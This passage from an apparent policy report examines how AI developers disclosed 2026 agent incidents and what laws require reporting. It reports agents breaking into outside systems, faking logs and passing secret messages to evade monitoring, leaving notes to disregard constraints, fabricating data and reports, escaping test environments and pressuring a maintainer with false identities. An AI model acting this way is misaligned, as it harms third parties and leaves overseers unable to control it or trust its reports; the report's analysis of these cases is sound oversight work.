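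Anthropic's first disclosures followed another firm's admission. After the Hugging Face news, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its models had entered three organisations' systems during tests that mistakenly gave them internet access. The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing* reports that this review missed a set of sessions containing a fourth case. Anthropic said it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missing sessions in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent research organisation Anthropic had engaged to investigate. The outside investigation therefore helped uncover the fourth case before METR had published anything.

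METR had also examined the Hugging Face case, in a 91-page report based on partial access to OpenAI's data. Anthropic promised METR more access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and conversations with employees, who would be allowed to share confidential information.

Anthropic's October cases are the best evidence of firms voluntarily disclosing incidents that others might never have discovered. In one, which Hoefer describes, Anthropic had set a model to work on a mock-up of a visa application form. The mock-up did not load, so the model went to the State Department's live website and submitted 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. In the other, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. The department and the police both had the evidence in their files, but neither seems to have identified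 the sender before Anthropic came forward.

This still does not prove that a developer will disclose an incident that outsiders are unlikely to discover. By October, journalists and independent researchers were looking for AI incidents, and METR had wide access to Anthropic's transcripts, so detection was probably more likely than in the spring, when OpenAI's agents were posting on the wiki.

Other developers have also been slow to disclose incidents. Google did not confirm a May event until September, after a press report. Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, have reported cases months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

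In November, a letter to the White House from Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds drew wider attention to a report by the Canadian developer Cohere that a Chinese-made Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation during testing. Unlike the other disclosures, this one concerned another developer's model, so Cohere had much less to lose. Under the earlier hypothesis, airlines were likewise expected to share news about the aircraft they buy sooner than manufacturers would share news about their own designs.

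### OpenAI's reporting policy of 16 September

OpenAI promised a policy when it confirmed the wiki case, and eleven days later it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then establish what happened, what remains unknown and whether it affected anyone outside the company. They also decide whether to make the case public.

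Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes OpenAI's three tracks for publishing cases. OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days, and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those in which it may have to notify another organisation, have no fixed timetable. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the Hugging Face intrusion would have gone on this last track.

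OpenAI's policy sets the firmest deadlines for the mildest cases. American nuclear plants, by contrast, have one hour to report an emergency and 60 days to write up most events. OpenAI has a reasonable motive for taking longer over serious intrusions, since publishing too early could expose a weakness that the victim has not repaired. But that is a reason to separate the first notice from the full report. An American airline has to notify investigators immediately, with only the basic facts, and explains the event later. OpenAI did something similar in July, publishing preliminary findings a day after making the connection and a technical report five weeks later, but its policy does not commit it to doing so again.

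OpenAI's disclosure policy is voluntary, so the company can still withhold a case, as *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) points out. OpenAI published six incident reports with the policy. In one, an unreleased model in training wrote notes 27 times telling its later sessions to disregard their normal constraints. In another, a model used exposed credentials without permission while looking for earnings figures for a California county, still could not find them, and made them up. A third model uploaded a file to the internet so that it would have something to cite.

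By mid-October the list had grown to 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of them happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI marked two of the latest four as critical. In one of these, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. OpenAI's report does not name the website, which may protect an owner who still has a weakness to fix but also prevents outsiders from checking whether OpenAI told the government concerned.

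The most recent case on the list dates from 6 October, when a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. OpenAI published the case within ten days. This does not establish that delays have fallen from months to days since the summer, because a list drawn up in mid-October can include an October incident only if OpenAI found it almost at once. Better monitoring may well have shortened delays, but any October incidents that staff discover in January will be added later and will raise the average.

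### The reasons the firms gave for waiting

OpenAI said it had kept quiet about the wiki because the posts were not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also said the AI community had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* objects that the company had signed the EU's code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines for serious cases, but concedes that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories. The lack of a standard is a fair explanation for not publishing a report, but a weaker one for not telling a website's owner, because doing so requires no agreed definition of misalignment.

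In late September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave another reason for the delay. He admitted that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked". According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, he said it was weighing transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and to work with the organisations affected. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, so the volume of logs could easily explain why OpenAI took until August to find what had happened in June. It explains less about why OpenAI then took weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Working with an affected organisation is a reason to delay telling the public, but not to delay telling the organisation, since the work can't begin until it knows.

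OpenAI also said that it first reviewed the cases with the most severe effects on other parties and left activity that looked like spam for later. That order makes sense for limiting harm, but the mild cases may contain the early warnings. The wiki posts were a nuisance, but they showed agents communicating through unapproved channels, which OpenAI later described as central to the Hugging Face incident.

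Anthropic's explanation for its incomplete first search suggests that speed conflicted with thoroughness. If it had checked every set of transcripts before publishing, it might have announced all four intrusions together, but later. Announcing three in July and correcting the count in September was probably better for other developers, who could start checking their own tests in the meantime.

### Near-misses for what harm?

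The July intrusion harmed Hugging Face, where the agents obtained a limited amount of private data. For developers who rely on its platform, it was closer to a near-miss, because the agents had also collected credentials to production systems across four regions and could have done far more damage. OpenAI went further and called the incident a "warning shot" about people losing control of AI. It is much less certain how close the incident came to such a loss of control. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and Hugging Face contained them, but they had also coordinated an attack that nobody had ordered.

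Anthropic's cases divide in the same way. The 20 visa applications did little harm to the State Department, and because it processed none of them, any decisions it might have made on false information were near-misses. A false homicide tip wastes some police time and can also send detectives after an innocent person. Whether patients had a near-miss in the Medicare case depends on what the non-public files contained.

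In October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that treats the developer's loss of control as the harm. As Hoefer describes it, a "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions without instructions and compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not this affects anyone outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Under these definitions the visa applications appear to be a control incident, though they were only a near-miss for the public. An agent's failed attempt to escape its test environment may be a control near-miss even if no outsider was ever in danger.

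Some of OpenAI's published cases are better described as hazards than as near-misses. Notes telling a model to disregard its constraints could cause trouble, but they lead to a near-miss only if a later session acts on them. In another of the first six reports, agents read notes that others had left in a software repository and acted on them. That case came closer to harm, and it is more useful to other developers because it shows what happened after the notes were written.

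### Praise, and what the critics wanted instead

After the July disclosure, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, and some observers praised OpenAI's frankness. David Krueger, who founded the advocacy group Evitable, disagreed. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, he said, "Let's not celebrate them for telling us about it," and added that he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk.

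Krueger objects to the tests themselves, and a good report does not answer that objection. But if developers meet as much anger for disclosing an incident as for hiding one, they have less reason to disclose. It seems possible to credit a company for reporting early and still condemn what it reported. The Philadelphia police came close to this position when they criticised how long Anthropic took. Such criticism gives developers a reason to look harder and report sooner.

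Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, criticised descriptions of the incident as agents going "rogue", which she said hide the faulty rewards and weak test environments that people had built. OpenAI's account partly supports her. The company found that training had reinforced similar behaviour, that 198 of the 898 test tasks had never produced a correct answer, and that the tests lacked safeguards it used elsewhere. Reports that dwell on a model's strange notes to itself can distract from such causes, just as blaming Flight 514's captain would have distracted from the unclear clearance. The most useful disclosures therefore describe how staff set up the training and tests as well as what the agent did.

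Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Institute, agreed that disclosure was valuable but did not trust firms to keep volunteering it, and wanted the government to be able to see what happens inside them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Mother Jones in July that the system for protecting the public was "deeply insufficient", and that fixing it meant reducing the commercial and geopolitical pressure on firms to keep developing. The wiki case, which became public about six weeks after Wildeford spoke, is good evidence for his view. The October cases count somewhat against it, though he could reply that they came only after a summer of exposure.

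### The cases nobody can count

The published cases may be a very small share of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many were not yet public, and most had caused no known harm outside the companies. The figure came from unnamed sources, who said it could grow much larger.

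A number that large is plausible, but it mixes very different events. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make a model misbehave. Anthropic, for example, reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise complete. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about 670,000 runs. An attempt that staff provoked, expected and contained is evidence about the model, but it is hardly a near-miss. The total also depends on what counts as one incident. OpenAI's case of the 27 notes is one report, and the 17,000 wiki posts could be one incident or thousands.

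Dividing OpenAI's 19 cases by tens of thousands would therefore not give a meaningful disclosure rate. OpenAI warns that its reports describe individual instances and do not show how often misalignment happens. Ranking developers by the number of cases they have disclosed would also be a mistake, because a developer with none may have safer agents or may never have searched its logs. Similarly, the US Army's lack of near-miss reports around Washington's airport did not show that flying there was safe.

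Researchers used the overlap between two databases to estimate how many shipping accidents went unreported. The same method would work badly for AI incidents. Outsiders mostly find agents that have left traces on public websites, while only the developer can see what happened on its own network. The outsiders' and developers' lists are also not independent, because a company may acknowledge a case only after outsiders have found it. An estimate based on the overlap would miss the events that only the company could have detected.

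Anthropic's July review is more informative because it gives the number of sessions searched as well as the number of cases found. Three intrusions in 141,006 sessions is about one in 47,000. A fourth case turned up in sessions that the search had missed, so this figure describes only what one company found in the cybersecurity tests it searched.

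## AI: which incidents the law requires developers to report

OpenAI told the public about the intrusion at Hugging Face, but California's reporting law did not require it to tell the state, according to an official at the agency that would have received the report. The law had been in force for about six months at the time. The European Union already had its own rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three mostly require a report only after serious harm, which leaves out most near-misses.

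### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, applies to "frontier developers". These are developers that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. When the governor signed the law in September 2025, it covered only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

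A frontier developer must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event. Two are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. A third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. This is a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control.

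The remaining kind of incident is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The developer must report this only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.

Only the deception clause can cover a near-miss. If a thief copies a model's weights but has not yet used them to hurt anyone, the developer does not have to report the theft. The developer also does not have to report a model's escape if engineers stop it before anyone is hurt, unless the model also deceived them.

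The developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so imminent danger to life does not by itself create a duty to report.

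The report can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. But American nuclear plant operators must explain root causes and name the maker of each failed component. A California official who wanted to warn other developers would probably need to ask the reporting developer for more detail.

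Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though the office may share them with the governor, the legislature, federal authorities and other state agencies. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year. Because the law covers so few companies, readers may still be able to guess which one had the incident, much as a rare type of aircraft can identify a pilot.

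A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty, but this law sets no penalty for ignoring it. In the earlier model, a $1 million penalty and a 5% chance of detection give an expected cost of $50,000, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million. The law doesn't give developers immunity for what they report. Its main incentive for reporting is confidentiality, which may matter more to a developer than the fine.

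### What an employee may disclose

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they disclose certain dangers, including some that their employer has no duty to report. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies even if nobody has been hurt, but the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

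If a safety researcher at OpenAI had concluded in May that the agents' message board pointed to a danger of that kind, the researcher could have gone to the attorney general even if the company had nothing to report. It would have been difficult, though, to see so much danger in an improvised message board.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give anyone who uses it monthly updates and share the disclosures with directors and officers at least once a quarter. In court, an employee must show that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This is much stronger protection than a seafarer has when a company doesn't offer another contract.

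However, the protection excludes contractors, as the San Francisco Public Press noted. Other employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. An employee who told Hugging Face directly, or told a journalist, would not be using a route that SB 53 lists.

### New York shortens the deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered a broader range of incidents. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required large developers to disclose "each safety incident" within 72 hours, according to the text at Counsel Stack, a legal database. The San Francisco Public Press, describing that version while it was still a bill, reported that an event counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", so a near-miss could qualify. Examples included a model acting without a user's request or escaping.

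That version never took effect. Hochul had agreed on amendments with the legislature, and she signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now defines a critical safety incident the same way California does. New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline but dropped the trigger that covered near-misses.

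New York's deadline is also stricter than California's because of when it starts. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion, though it can still avoid learning the facts by not searching its logs.

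Reports go to DIGIT, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services that also accepts reports from the public. New York has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that this notice does not replace the 72-hour report. The reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, even after DIGIT passes them to another agency. DIGIT's first annual summary is due in 2028.

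If a large developer fails to report, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent audits (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*). Audits could matter more than a shorter deadline if the auditors look for incidents that the developer has missed.

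### The European Union's definition and its code

The EU's AI Act uses one definition of "serious incident" for two separate reporting duties. The definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
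- serious harm to property or the environment.

These thresholds are far lower than California's 50 casualties or $1 billion, and one death is enough. But the harm must still have happened.

Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Few reports under Article 73 are likely before those rules apply, because they determine which systems are high-risk.

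Article 55 covers general-purpose models, such as those OpenAI builds, that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the models. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive.

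Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which is hundreds of times the maximum in California. The Commission may never impose a fine close to that size.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Code replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines for a first report.

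| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline after the developer becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the copying of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

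The cybersecurity category matters for near-misses because it doesn't require anyone to have suffered one of the Act's four harms. If a thief copied a model's weights but had not yet used them, a developer following the Code would probably have to report the theft within five days, while California law would not require a report.

Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Beijing-based body, assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near-misses.

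### Testing the laws on the Hugging Face breach

The table shows how each definition applies to the July 2026 intrusion. New York's law was not yet in force, but its definition would produce the same results as California's.

| Trigger | Does the breach meet it? |
|---|---|
| California and New York: access to model weights causing death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| California and New York: harm from a catastrophic risk | No. The agents carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, but the known harm was far below the threshold |
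| California and New York: loss of control causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of the agents, but nobody was hurt |
| California and New York: deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| EU AI Act: one of the four listed harms | Probably not, unless the private data that the agents obtained involved a breach of data protection rights |
| EU Code of Practice: serious cybersecurity breach | Probably yes, within five days |

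California's officials decided that the breach fell outside the law. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His conclusion is easy to defend for the three kinds of event that require harm, but much harder to defend for deception, which does not.

METR's independent report in late August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring. METR published this finding after Snow testified, so he may not have known about it.

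The exception for evaluations may not apply either. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had switched off the models' safety filters to find out how good they were at hacking, which is not obviously a test of whether a model will deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* nevertheless reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

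The remaining question is whether the deception demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers were not close to killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. A prosecutor could answer that the law lists unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, that the agents did both, and that OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot. Both readings seem reasonable, and the developer is the first to choose between them. It faces the same temptation not to report as a chemical plant's operator deciding whether an event "could reasonably have" caused a catastrophic release.

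If the deception clause applied, OpenAI's 15 days to report would have started by 20 July, when it linked its agents to the intrusion. It disclosed the incident publicly a day later, so a report to the state would have added little. The law would have mattered more for the earlier warnings in May and early July, if OpenAI had recognised them as deception.

It is also uncertain whether EU law required OpenAI to report the intrusion. OpenAI has signed the Code, and under the five-day limit its first report would have been due by 25 July. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, but the intrusion involved an unreleased model as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED doesn't name them. Even if OpenAI failed to tell the AI Office in July, the Commission did not yet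 have the power to fine it.

### How California's trigger became so narrow

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first proposed a stronger bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that regulating only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security". Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach, because it gave the state several ways to act. The bill would also have required annual audits by outsiders.

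Wiener gave a political explanation for the weaker law, telling KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill that would be "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign". In July 2025, the draft of SB 53 still required developers to report the theft or unauthorised modification of model weights if it could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September limited this to cases that result in death or injury. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who had requested the individual changes, Wiener's staff said they were unable to answer.

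Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, explained that a thief who fully controls a model's weights can train out the safeguards its developer trained in. By the time someone has been injured, it may be too late to recover the weights or warn anyone. Requiring harm before a theft must be reported therefore excludes the reports that would have been most useful for preventing harm.

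There is also a case for a narrow trigger. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Developers and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, so a rule covering every rule-breaking agent could send a small office more reports than it can handle. That is a good reason not to require a report of every attempt, but it doesn't justify leaving out an actual break-in at another company. A list of concrete events, like the one American airlines use, could include unauthorised access to an outside system and omit failed attempts.

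Mission Local reports that the law also did not cover the later cases at Anthropic and Meta, or OpenAI's German wiki case. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the law requires almost no reports, the state can learn very little from their absence about how safe the developers are.

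### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI developer to seek changes to the law and says the company had once opposed it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024, but Wiener had not yet introduced SB 53 then, and the bill OpenAI's leaders fought that year was SB 1047. In 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom arguing that any company complying with a federal or international framework should count as complying with California's rules. The final law includes a limited version of this, allowing developers to follow a federal reporting standard that the state has approved as at least equivalent.

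Engadget quotes OpenAI as asking for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. A monitoring duty would have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. It would also address late detection, the main cause of delay in 2026.

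But the quoted proposal would require developers to monitor, and doesn't say they would have to report what they found. It also concerns danger to third parties, so the definition might not cover a case where a developer caught an agent breaking through the company's internal controls before the agent could threaten anyone else. However, OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against such behaviour.

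California does not appear to have amended the law by late November 2026. OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislative session ended. In November, The Paypers still gave the deadline as 15 days, and Ziosi (2026) wrote in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that California still needed to ensure sufficient reporting of serious incidents to the government.

A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated. The law requires the state's technology department to recommend changes every year, starting by January 2027. The department must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

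### What general US law catches

No federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, as CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, explained in September. Three federal agencies published guidance on control incidents in October, but following it is voluntary. Federal law therefore requires a developer to report an agent's alarming behaviour in a test only if a more general rule covers the event.

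The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies with publicly traded shares to disclose any cybersecurity incident that is material to investors. The company must publicly describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business. The disclosure is due within four business days after the company decides that the incident is material, which may be well after the company discovers it. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision.

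OpenAI and Hugging Face were both privately held in July 2026, so the SEC rule did not apply to either. Even for a listed developer, materiality is a poor test for near-misses, because a large company could lose control of an agent for several days without noticeably affecting its profits. The test may also become harder to meet as developers grow, because the same incident matters less to investors in a company with more revenue.

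Company filings are a poor place to look for AI near-misses, because when only the company knows about an event, nobody else can question its judgement that the event was not material.

All 50 states require companies to notify people after breaches of certain kinds of personal data, and federal law adds duties in health care and finance. These laws mainly apply to the organisation that held the data, so any duty to tell users about the July intrusion would probably have fallen on Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. The breach laws generally don't apply if an agent breaks in but takes no personal data, even if its escape was serious.

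The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that deceives consumers, for example by concealing known weaknesses in its safeguards. This gives developers a reason not to make false claims about safety, but it doesn't require them to report incidents. A company can also reduce the risk of making a misleading statement by saying less.

### Federal proposals and their triggers

Several proposals would fill part of the federal gap, but they differ on what would trigger a duty to report. The table draws on Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

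| Proposal | Trigger | Consequence | Would it cover the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Jay Obernolte) | AI incidents, including cybersecurity incidents | The developer reports | Probably |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Representative Nathaniel Moran) | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents | The developer reports to the Commerce Department within seven days | Probably, depending on the department's thresholds |
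| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy) | Hacking by an AI agent | Lawsuits against the agent's operator or developer | Probably, but for liability only |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Major safety incidents; for outside evaluators, an "imminent enumerated risk" | The developer reports to the Commerce Department; evaluators do so within 72 hours | Depends on the meaning of "major" |

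Moran introduced his bill in June, before the intrusion. It is the broadest of the four because developers would have to report dangerous capabilities as well as events. A model that could break into a hospital's network would be reportable as a hazard even if it had never done so. The Commerce Department would set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts, and would have to report the most serious incidents to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department could update the thresholds faster than Congress could, but developers could also argue for thresholds so high that they would rarely have to report.

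The FRONTIER Act would add independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The government could then act on a report, but developers could become more reluctant to send one if it might close their main business, a consequence that a chemical plant does not usually expect when it reports a stuck valve.

The Hawley-Murphy bill would probably make agents safer, because developers that had to pay for break-ins would take more care to prevent them. But it could also discourage developers from reporting incidents. In the earlier example, when the chance of detection rose to 20%, reporting became cheaper than silence, at $3 million compared with an expected $4.6 million. Suppose that lawsuits add $10 million whenever an incident becomes known, whoever reveals it. Reporting then costs $13 million, while the expected cost of silence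 rises only to $6.6 million, so the company stays silent. A separate duty to report, with a large enough penalty for concealment, could offset this.

Anthropic's draft addresses a weakness that the state laws share by giving a legal duty to report to evaluators, who are outside the company but would have access to its models. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and regularly review each developer. They would have to report an "imminent" risk even if it had not yet caused harm. But "imminent" may exclude a near-miss that is already over, such as the escape of an agent that engineers have since contained.

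The draft would also override some state laws on incident reporting. This could strengthen or weaken reporting, depending largely on how the final text defines a major incident. Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, so it has an interest in how Congress writes that definition.

Senator Maria Cantwell has published a framework, not yet a bill, with a reporting trigger better suited to near-misses. According to Crowell & Moring, it would require developers to promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents and failures of critical safeguards. The July breach would very likely have qualified, and OpenAI's internal outage of 4 July might have too.

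None of these proposals had become law when Crowell & Moring reviewed them on 18 November 2026. The FRONTIER Act then had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, while Anthropic's text was still a private draft shared with members of Congress. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Crowell & Moring consider the scope and timing of any law uncertain because Democrats will control the new Congress while a Republican remains in the White House.

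## AI: voluntary reporting channels and the dispute over legal protection

Because the law rarely requires AI developers to report near-misses, most reports will have to be voluntary. In the second half of 2026, both the US government and the industry proposed channels for these reports. None of the channels offers developers the waiver of penalties that American pilots can get by reporting to NASA, and people disagree about whether any should.

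### The federal practices

On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA); and CISA, which helps defend American computer networks. They call AI "super intelligence", the term President Trump has told federal officials to use.

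The agencies' term "control incident" covers significant uninstructed actions that break the operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an analysis by lawyers, calls "uninstructed" the critical qualifier, meaning that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and the agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it falls outside the definition. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI is the source. The intrusion at Hugging Face was both. An agent can also cause a control incident without breaking into anything, for example by making a payment nobody authorised.

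A control near-miss requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, so the term covers far more than California's definition. The message board that OpenAI's agents improvised in May would probably have qualified as a near-miss, and their unauthorised use of the internet may already have been a control incident.

The developer still has to judge what is "significant" and what was foreseeable. A British test shows how events can be misclassified. According to *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that agents had taken unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, so for the software's users this was a near-miss. Under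 the American definitions, it looks like a full control incident, because the agent had already gone beyond its task. A developer that classified events by the harm to outsiders would put it in the wrong category.

The agencies ask developers to preserve the model's weights, intermediate versions saved during training, the test environment and network logs, as far as an investigation needs them. The logs should be tamper-resistant and detailed enough to reconstruct what each agent did and the reasoning it produced. Developers should also keep records of actions that a safeguard rejected. These records are especially useful for near-misses because they show which barrier held and what it stopped. People should verify the key facts, and developers should cross-check them with models from a different family. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts was incomplete, which suggests why a second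 check is worthwhile.

The developer should notify everyone whose systems the agents compromised, including those the agents only passed through to reach another target. It should give the victims' investigators timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal duty to report, it should voluntarily send accounts of control incidents and near-misses to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that developers should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

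TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the agencies wrote mainly for developers. About half of the incidents disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The criticism is a little unfair, since the agencies do tell developers to notify victims, and Mitiga has a commercial interest in the subject. But the article rightly points out that an organisation that an agent enters has its own evidence, in logs that the agent and its developer can't edit. If more organisations kept and searched such logs, developers would find it harder to keep these events to themselves.

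### A weak recipient

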